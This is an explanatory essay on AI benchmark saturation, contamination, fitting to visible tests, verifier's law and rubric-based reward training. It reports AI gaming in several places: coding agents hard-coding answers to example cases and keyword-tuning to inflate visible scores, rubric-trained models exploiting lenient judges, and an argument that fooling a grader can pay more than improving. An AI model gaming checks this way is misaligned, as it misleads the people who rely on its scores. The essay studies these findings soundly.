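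Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, built FrontierMath from original problems and keeps most of them private. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, some of which would take a specialist days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer. Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% at launch to 13% for GPT-5 Pro and then 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath problems. The *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page lists 12 corrections and seven removals among that tier's 50 problems. If none of those 19 problems could be solved as originally marked, the highest possible score before the changes was 62%. Part of the later rise in scores may therefore come from better answer keys. Experts had vetted the problems, but few outsiders could spot mistakes because the problems were private.

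QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The revised tier has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of them.

OpenAI's access may have contaminated its models' FrontierMath scores, because it funded the benchmark and can see many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI holds back the rest, so scores on the two sets can be compared. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it could not. On the easier tiers, where OpenAI has all the problems but only some of the solutions, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there was no clear sign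 that access helped. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is even harder to attribute to access, because the model can have failed at most one of the problems that Epoch AI had held back.

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning across many disciplines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, which may account for part of the rise.

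The benchmark is less saturated than the other two, but some of the remaining 26 points may be impossible to gain. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the benchmark, have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. Both the model and the questions were different, so the lower score does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% was inflated.

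### Skill, contamination or fitting to the test

A rising score can have three causes, and each predicts a different result on new tasks:

- If a model has become more skilled, it should also do better on new tasks, including ones that look different from the benchmark.
- If contamination raised the score, the gain should disappear on tasks the model could not have seen, even if they look just like the old ones.
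- If developers have fitted the model to the benchmark's visible format, the gain should carry over to new tasks in that format but shrink when the format changes.

Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes how developers could fit a model to a benchmark without cheating. They study what makes the benchmark's tasks difficult and add similar examples to the training data. The model then gets more practice at fixing reported bugs in well-known projects than at building features with a company's private libraries. The article argues that benchmark scores therefore rise faster than results in ordinary work, but it offers no measurements. Two other studies measured what happens when people or agents repeatedly adjust a system while watching its score on a few visible tasks.

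### A competition with hidden tasks

In the IBM-led study *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analysed a competition to build agents for maintaining industrial equipment, such as chillers. Of the 149 registered teams, about two dozen scored above zero. Every entry used the same model, Llama 3 70B, so teams could improve their scores only by changing the prompts and code around it. One track was for planning and the other was for carrying out a fixed plan.

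Teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving unfamiliar kinds of equipment. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for the 20 planning entries and −0.13 for the 13 execution entries, where 1 means the entries ranked in the same order and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The execution entry with the highest public score fell from 72.7% to 45.5% on the hidden scenarios, while two others rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

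The −0.13 is weak evidence of fitting. With 11 scenarios, each one is worth nine points and a score near 55% has a standard error of 15 points, so equally good entries would often change places by chance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result only suggestive. Average execution scores barely fell, from 54.6% to 53.2%. Planning scores dropped by 11 points on average, which is more consistent with fitting, but the hidden planning scenarios may have been harder, and choosing each team's best public result favours lucky scores.

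The planning track gives clearer evidence that a benchmark can stop separating entries even when the top score is well below 100%. An entry equivalent to the organisers' starter code and one with a prompt 12 times as long tied for the top public score of 72.7%. On the hidden scenarios, the entry with the longer prompt did better by one scenario.

A model judge scored the competition, which may have added more noise. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports that on 30 scenarios from PHMForge, a different benchmark for equipment maintenance, the model judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between people. Nobody has shown that the competition's judge was equally unreliable.

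The same paper proposes ranking agents partly by how well they keep their rank on new tasks. One of its tests would reword requests, rename equipment and add irrelevant details. An agent that had learned the underlying job should do about as well as before, while one fitted to particular wording would do worse. The proposal still needs a controlled study.

### Agents that fit their work to the examples

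*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests fitting more directly. It has coding agents build or improve other agents from written requirements. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent builds a new agent from scratch, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. It receives two example cases and can test its work on them while building. The evaluators then freeze the finished agent and run it on six unseen cases, and a model judge marks the results against a rubric based on the requirements.

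In 11 of the 50 attempts at these building tasks, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples by the end of development. Those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of them contained hard-coded answers to its two examples.

Fitting to the examples explains only part of this gap. The examples cover a small part of the requirements, and the evaluators chose unseen cases that test parts the examples leave out, so a product could fail because the coding agent never built a required feature. Many products also didn't run properly. Of the unseen test runs that the researchers traced, 58% failed a basic validity check, usually because the program crashed or timed out.

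The five tasks that involved improving an existing agent are a cleaner test, because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The coding agents raised scores by 13.1 points on the visible cases but 1.8 on the unseen ones. On PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote special instructions for the kinds of task in the visible cases and chose between them by keyword. This raised the visible score by 59.4 points and lowered the unseen score by 15.1.

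Examples can still help an agent understand what the user wants. With no examples, products for translating PDFs scored zero on unseen cases. With two examples, they averaged 34.3, and two more made no difference. For a task of making editable slides, two examples raised the average from 4.2 to 33.5, but four lowered it to 15.2. Each average comes from only three attempts, and scores varied a lot between attempts.

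The gap was also smaller when the researchers rebuilt all ten products with a longer time limit for each case and an added requirement for how the products should run. The rebuilt products averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases. *AgentSWE* is therefore good evidence that coding agents fit their work to visible examples, but the size of the gap depends on the conditions. It does not show that AI companies have fitted their models to SWE-bench or any other benchmark in the same way.

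### Can new benchmarks keep up?

In a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks there, argue that saturation is manageable. Burnham's main argument is that people can build a new benchmark whenever they want an AI system to do a task and it still fails after half a day of effort. Better models can also attempt more kinds of work, so there is more to measure.

Some benchmarks have lasted through large advances. Burnham's example is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023. By his estimate, it took about two years to saturate, even though models that reason at length before answering arrived in the meantime. He also thinks a benchmark can be useful even if models have already solved it when it is released, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number.

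Adamczewski favours tasks whose difficulty can be raised without changing the format. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to recreate a program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation and can run the original on different inputs. The programs can range from simple utilities to some of the largest ever written.

MirrorCode also shows how quickly such a plan can go out of date. Adamczewski expected it to be very hard, but models had already solved many of its early tasks before release. One was to recreate a 16,000-line program, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. Larger programs would keep the benchmark useful for longer, but they wouldn't test whether an agent can decide what a program should do, because the agent only has to reproduce what the original does.

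The case against building new benchmarks to keep up with models is that it takes too much money and time. Advanced benchmarks can cost millions of dollars to build, and if preparing the infrastructure takes six months, models may have caught up by the time it is ready. Burnham suggests trying a few tasks first and abandoning the idea if models solve them. AI also makes the work faster, about twice as fast by Adamczewski's rough estimate. But Burnham says AI is less helpful for finding suitable new mathematics problems, and he reviews every problem for one of Epoch AI's benchmarks himself.

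Spending more on a benchmark is reasonable if its results are valuable enough, and Burnham suggests thinking of benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue. Spending more works best when a program can grade the models' work. If experts must spend hours reviewing each new model's work, as on GDPval, the cost continues after the benchmark is built. Developers can also update an existing benchmark with harder tasks, as Cognition did with FrontierCode 2.0, but scores on the new version can't be compared directly with the old ones.

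Open research problems avoid some of these difficulties. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. There is no complete published solution for a model to memorise, and the proof checker Lean grades each proof automatically. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Four other models solved none.

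The score is low partly because Bloom looked for the most difficult and interesting problems still open after AI systems had solved several famous ones. The benchmark also gives no credit for a correct argument that a model cannot express in Lean. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's 3% shows that its near-perfect score on Tier 4 did not mean it had mastered research mathematics. The 3% does not invalidate the gain on Tier 4, because the model also solved almost all of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see. But scores on Tier 4 now have so little room to rise that it can hardly show whether the next model is better.

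## Do hard-to-measure skills improve more slowly, and why?

Programs grade both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and AI companies can use the same kind of program to train a model. Many researchers therefore expect agents to improve fastest at work that a program can check, and more slowly at skills like judgment and strategy. That expectation is about speed, and Todd (2026) points out in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. An agent could be two years behind on strategy and still be improving as fast as it once did in programming.

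### Training with an automatic check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check scores a model's attempts, and the training software reinforces the successful ones. For a bug-fixing task, it works roughly like this:

1. The model attempts the task several times, say eight. Its outputs involve some chance, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
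3. The software adjusts the model to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.
4. The adjusted model attempts the next tasks, and the cycle repeats many times.

In a common version, the size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's score minus the group's average. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When the model's chance of success is p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is:

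1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 94% for a task that the model solves 30% of the time, but only 8% for one that it solves 1% of the time. A good check therefore helps little until the model sometimes succeeds.

Slow checks limit how many rounds of training a model can go through. If training takes 1,000 rounds and each check takes a minute, checking takes about 17 hours in total. If each check means waiting three months to see whether a marketing plan worked, the same training would take 250 years. Trying many plans at once wouldn't solve this, because each round starts from the model that the previous round produced. The developer could train on records of old marketing plans instead, but the model would then learn from other people's attempts rather than from its own mistakes.

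Checks that take a lot of expert time limit the number of attempts. If an expert needs an hour to judge each attempt, 1,000 rounds of 100 attempts would take 100,000 hours. That is about 50 times the expert time OpenAI needed to grade one model for GDPval's main results.

A model needs more attempts to learn the same thing when its grader makes random errors. If the grader passes a share s of good work and a share f of bad work, good work is s − f more likely than bad work to earn the reward. The number of attempts needed to detect that difference grows roughly with 1/(s − f)². The memo grader from earlier, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.30, would need about 2.4 times as many attempts as a perfect one. If s − f were only 0.1, it would need about 100 times as many. A consistent bias does more harm than random errors. If the grader always scores long memos higher, for example, the model learns to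 write long memos.

### Verifier's law

Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", which he calls verifier's law. He adds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that a neural network learns most when it can make many adjustments and each one carries a lot of information.

"Proportional" can't be meant literally, because Wei gives no unit for verifiability or for ease of training, and no way to combine his five properties into one number. Without one, there is no way to tell whether a task with a fast but noisy check is more verifiable than one with a slow but exact check. A weaker version of the law is still plausible, since it follows from how the training works: if two tasks are otherwise alike, the one with the better check is easier to train on.

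Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But almost every popular benchmark is easy to verify, so there are few hard-to-verify ones to compare them with. A fair test would need hard-to-verify benchmarks that people had put as much effort into solving.

The prediction that AI will solve all easily verified tasks is hard to disprove without a deadline, since any unsolved task might be impossible or just need more time. Wei does give a rough deadline for problems with all five properties, which he expects AI to solve within "the next few years" if they can be solved at all. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Google has used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes solutions and improves the best ones, on problems of this kind.

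In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s. Those computers automated jobs such as bookkeeping because people could write down the exact steps. He argues that AI automates what people can verify, provided that a model can restart the task, attempt it many times, and get an automatic reward for each attempt.

One of Karpathy's conditions, which is not among Wei's five properties, is that an agent can start the task again. This rules out a lot of work. An agent can attempt a bug fix 1,000 times from the same copy of the code, but it can't negotiate 1,000 times with the same client, because the client will remember the first offer. For tasks that fail his conditions, Karpathy thinks progress has to come from imitating people or from skills that happen to carry over from other training. He expects these tasks to lag, but doesn't say by how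 much.

Rates of improvement are also hard to compare across skills. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of change. A model that gains ten points on a programming benchmark and five on a writing benchmark hasn't necessarily improved twice as much at programming.

### Checks that help during the work

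Verifier's law is about training, but Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in April 2026 that easy checks also help an agent while it works. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he describes agents that write a set of tests for a large software project and then spend a very long time using them to improve the software. An agent may make many bad decisions along the way, but it keeps finding and fixing the problems they cause.

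Being able to find mistakes can matter a lot in a long project. Suppose a project has 100 steps, the agent has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and any mistake left at the end ruins the project. If the agent can't find its mistakes, it succeeds 13% of the time. If tests let it find and repair 95% of them, it succeeds 90% of the time, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

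Greenblatt divides tasks into three classes:

- **Tasks that the agent can easily check itself.** An example is copying an existing program, since the agent can compare the two programs' outputs.
- **Tasks that only the developer can easily check.** A question with a hidden answer key is one. A program can mark the answer during training, but the agent can't find out whether it is right before submitting it.
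- **Tasks that are hard for anyone to check.** Choosing a research direction would belong here.

He thinks agents lose much more from being unable to check their own work than from the developer also being unable to check it easily. If so, checks help more during the work than during training, and verifier's law leaves out this larger benefit.

Greenblatt also estimated that agents' 50% time horizons were about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's suite. He had previously expected a factor of four, but now considered even a factor well over 100 plausible. He thought horizons were two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite. These are one researcher's rough estimates, based partly on his own trials and on results he had seen before publication.

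If all of these horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 20 would put the easily checked tasks about 16 months ahead of METR's suite, and the company tasks would be four to six months behind it. Greenblatt didn't think the gap for company tasks was growing rapidly, so his figures suggest that progress on those tasks is delayed more than it is slower.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates a much larger gap. Naam used an index of benchmark scores to estimate models' horizons on METR's suite and compared them with horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's work and 41 times longer than those on Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

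Naam's figures don't directly contradict Greenblatt's, which are for 50% success and came out months earlier. Naam's benchmark horizons are also extrapolations from an index, not METR measurements. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so even a few impossible tasks could make an 80% horizon much shorter.

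Greenblatt thinks that agents' judgment, or ability to make sensible decisions when the right choice isn't obvious, is improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. He suggests that judgment comes mostly from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, except in areas with a lot of reinforcement learning. He guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. In his experience, poor judgment also limits the quality of agents' code, even when the task is very well specified. METR's weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance of agents' code has risen more slowly than test scores would fit this view.

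### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics gives the clearest examples of fast progress on work that can be checked. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The agents produced a computer-checked proof that under a smooth outside force, a flow that starts out well behaved can reach infinite speed.

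The origin of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much credit the agents should get for the idea, but not whether the proof is correct.

In December, Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, which the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every linear operator (a rule for transforming the points of a space) of a certain well-behaved type, on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller part of the space into itself. An Anthropic model constructed an operator that doesn't, and a formal version of the proof passed computer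 checks.

A reliable check makes it worthwhile to try the same problem many times. If a single attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, which a proof checker can identify. A thousand strategy memos might also include a brilliant one, but someone would have to recognise it.

These successes support the weak version of verifier's law better than the strong one. Mathematical proof lacks one of Wei's five properties, a graded reward. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt says there is often no easy way to tell whether a mathematician is close to success, whereas an AI researcher who wants to halve a model's training time can see when they are halfway there. Yet AI has made some of its most impressive progress in mathematics. Easy checking doesn't guarantee success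 either, since GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

Patel also pointed out that AI had produced impressive answers to specific questions, but no new theory on the scale of group theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a new concept will be useful to other mathematicians for the next century. Greenblatt replied that founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics, and that AI had already found new constructions and ways of thinking about problems, which he considers smaller achievements of the same kind. The interview seems to predate the December proof, since it refers to Mythos 5 as a current model. But that proof also answers a specific question, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

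### Are checkable tasks just easier to split up?

Agents may succeed at easily checked tasks partly because those tasks have other advantages. For example, they are often easy to split up. If a program fails 500 tests, a developer can treat each failure as a small job and give it to a different agent. The agents might do well because the jobs are small rather than because a program checks them.

Some tasks have one of these properties without the other:

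| | Easy to split up | Hard to split up |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Copying a program one feature at a time | Finding a proof that depends on one new idea |
| **Hard to check** | Writing a fair summary of each of 300 interviews | Choosing a company's strategy |

Agents should do much better on tasks in the top row than in the bottom row if checking matters, and better on tasks in the left column than in the right if splitting matters. A study would need tasks of similar length in all four groups and a comparison of several generations of models to find out which group improves fastest.

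Greenblatt distinguishes how easily a task can be checked from how much it needs new ideas and how far an agent can do it in small steps. Software that runs many processes at once is harder to build in small steps, even with good tests. His own trials suggest that these factors matter. In two large software projects, agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was just as easy to check, but where people had already made most of the easy improvements, agents made progress worth between a few days and a little over a week of work. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

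The mathematical proofs are counterevidence, since they apparently required more than completing many small tasks. But 10,000 agents can search for an idea in parallel even when the proof itself can't be split among them.

Uneven investment is another possible cause. AI companies earn money from programming tools and want agents that speed up their own research, so they may have put more effort into programming and AI research than into, say, social work. Greenblatt gives this as one reason AI is especially good at AI research. If investment is the main cause, a neglected skill could start improving quickly once companies work on it, even if its results are hard to check.

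The kind of work poorly predicts success in OpenAI's data on its own research work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Code is usually considered easy to test, so checkability alone would hardly predict that agents would do worse on the coding tasks. Those tasks may have been harder or longer.

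### Measuring judgment in research

Research taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret the results, is a common example of a hard-to-measure skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of it with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposes experiments but doesn't write code. A separate agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

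Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model reached the same result in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

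The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The recent rate matches the growth in METR's time horizons, which seems to be strong evidence against a lag in judgment.

But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared the final scores from the same attempts, regardless of how much computing the model had used, the trend was much slower. On this measure, the best models' performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. The two trends can differ because improvements become harder to find as an attempt goes on. Better choices may then save many hours of computing but raise the final score only slightly. The slower trend is the relevant one for someone who wants better results rather than cheaper research.

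The tasks are also deliberately easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the model can see its score on practice data after each experiment, so in Greenblatt's terms the agent can check these tasks itself. TasteVal may therefore show how quickly judgment improves once someone has made it measurable, but not how quickly it improves where it is still hard to measure.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method on four of the tasks and running two models again:

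| Compute multiplier on the four tasks | Score visible | Scoring method hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Increase from the older model to the newer | 8.0-fold | 9.5-fold |

Hiding the score roughly halved each model's multiplier, but the newer model's advantage was about as large as before, so agents don't seem to have improved more slowly without the score. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models and four tasks, and even the halving was not statistically significant. It was also still clear what counted as improvement on the hidden-score tasks. In almost every attempt, the models built their own test data to replace the missing score, which would be much harder to do for a question like which problem a laboratory should work on next.

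Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model classify 540 solutions submitted by the tested models, and found none whose main component was new to the research literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts found none either. The human experts' solutions also had no such component, so its absence may not reflect a limit on AI judgment. The tasks may not require original ideas, or 40 hours of computing may be too little to develop them.

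The experts kept one advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment and so was more likely to mistake luck for progress. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

Another benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), gives the model no feedback. It measures how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. It includes only pairs for which the researchers were confident and gave clearly different scores. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

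Claude Opus 5 scored close to chance on TASTE but roughly matched the expert baseline on the four TasteVal tasks. One explanation is that an agent in TasteVal can recover from a bad choice after seeing the result, while in TASTE it has to be right the first time. But TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. The benchmark also has only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Almost all of the models scored too close to 50% to show how fast this skill is improving.

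Claude Opus 5.5 leads on TasteVal, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as still far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

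### Slow progress or unseen progress?

Agents may also be improving at hard-to-measure work without anyone noticing. If a person only asks whether an output is good enough to use, the answer can stay "no" for years while the outputs get steadily better.

One researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an AI safety experiment from 2018. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. The number had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Some of the later failures resulted from small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two programs cooperate.

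Arithmetic alone can produce such a jump. If a model meets each of 14 requirements 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it meets all of them in 0.7% of attempts. At 90% per requirement it succeeds in 23% of attempts, and at 99% in 87%, so most of the visible progress comes at the end.

The same researcher argues that in 2023 this task would have looked unsuitable for training with an automatic check, because the attempts were so bad that a check could barely have distinguished between them. Some of today's hard-to-verify tasks may look unsuitable for the same reason, but probably not all of them. Someone could write 14 requirements for the debate experiment because it had a published design, but nobody can write a similar list for a good research direction, however capable the models become. The example is also a single programming task, and newer models may have seen more discussion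 of the original experiment.

In METR's November update, its researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. This shows how far the models still were from designing useful evaluations, but if earlier models would also have scored zero, the result can't show whether models were getting closer.

Todd gives examples of visible progress on hard-to-verify work. In one benchmark, experts and models score more than 1,000 philosophical and conceptual arguments, and the models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts'. Todd extrapolates that they will reach parity in the first half of 2028. On a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The two results appear to come from different versions of the benchmark, so part of the rise could be due to differences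 between the tasks.

These examples are good evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence that it is improving at everything equally fast. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The trends cover only skills that someone has managed to measure. Todd also cites sales of books written partly by AI, but sales depend on price and marketing as well as the quality of the writing.

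Estimates of how fast AI is improving overall have the same limitation. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores. If improvement in judgment has not sped up as well, the gap between judgment and performance on well-specified tasks has been widening, but the index can't show this.

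Evaluators could tell slow progress from progress they have missed by keeping older models' work and having reviewers grade it together with newer models' work. Without knowing which model produced each piece, reviewers would rate how close it comes to being usable, a kind of rating METR's maintainers gave to patches. Comparing the ratings would show whether newer models had come closer, even if none of the work was usable.

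Different skills have no common scale, but evaluators could compare how fast they improve by using the dates when models match people at a given level. Suppose models matched a typical graduate at programming in 2024 and at strategy in 2026. If they then matched an expert programmer in 2026 and an expert strategist in 2028, strategy would have improved just as fast as programming and stayed two years behind. If they didn't match the expert strategist until 2030, the lag would have doubled to four years. People would still need to agree on who counts as an expert strategist.

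## Can models be trained on work that has no automatic check?

Strategy memos and medical advice have no automatic check, so developers who want to train a model on them need another source of reward. They can have a model grade the work against a rubric, wait to see how the work turns out, or restate the task so that a program can check it. They can also train the model on other tasks that can be checked and hope that the skill carries over.

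### Rubrics as rewards

Training with rubrics works much like training with tests, except that a model judge scores the answers. Experts or models write weighted criteria for each request. The reward for an answer is its rubric score, which is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a sample rubric for a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the problem too quickly is risky. Suppose answer A shows the calculation and recommends all 780 units. Answer B recommends 150 and explains the risk, but leaves out the calculation. Apart from one small penalty, which is omitted here, the rubric would mark them like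 this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose should be partial | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 3 | Half met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Met | Not met |
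| Interprets one of the blood values | 2 | Not met | Not met |

A strict judge gives answer A 8 of the 22 points (36%) and answer B 9 points (41%). A lenient judge might credit A with the half-met criterion, which would raise its reward to 50%. Training would then push the model towards A, the dangerous answer.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 health questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics. It scored 31.7% after training in which a judge instead rated each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer, and 23.9% when the judge had no reference answer. In the best version of rubric training, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall rating instead of adding up the criteria's weights.

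Another model wrote the rubrics for the 35.9% result, using reference answers. Rubrics written by doctors led to a similar score, 34.8%, but rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers led to only 32.0%. Models can therefore do much of the rubric writing, as long as they have good answers to work from.

In the main comparisons, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That can't explain all of the results, because training on science rubrics also raised scores on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, by up to 7% relative to training on simple ratings.

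*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used separate judges for training and testing. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better. The paper measured it as the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common error, in about a third of cases, was to credit a criterion with two required parts when the answer contained only one, as in the lenient mark for answer A.

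A better judge solved only part of the problem. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge during training, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. But when the same panel judged overall quality without rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

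The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is much easier to list what a medical answer should contain than every way it could mislead a patient. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics, and they trained each version only once. Their panel also consisted of models rather than doctors. Researchers have found that some model judges favour long answers, but that bias can't explain the result, because the panel preferred the original model's shorter answers.

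Rubric training could teach a model to mention everything a grader might look for. Its score on a benchmark graded with similar rubrics would then rise, even if doctors who read the whole answers liked them less.

Rubric rewards are most promising for tasks where experts can agree beforehand on most of what a good answer needs, such as summarising research or answering a common medical question. They are less suitable for choosing a company's strategy, because the directors may not agree on the criteria.

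### When the score rises and the work gets worse

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising a model's score on an imperfect measure after its work has stopped improving. At first, the model can usually raise its score most easily by doing better work, but later it may be easier to exploit the grader's mistakes.

The memo grader from earlier, which passes 95% of good memos and 30% of bad ones, shows how strong this incentive can be. If 30% of a model's memos are good, raising that share to 31% increases the overall pass rate by 0.65 percentage points. Making the bad memos more convincing, so that the grader passes 31% of them instead of 30%, increases it by 0.70 points, so the model is rewarded slightly more for fooling the grader than for improving.

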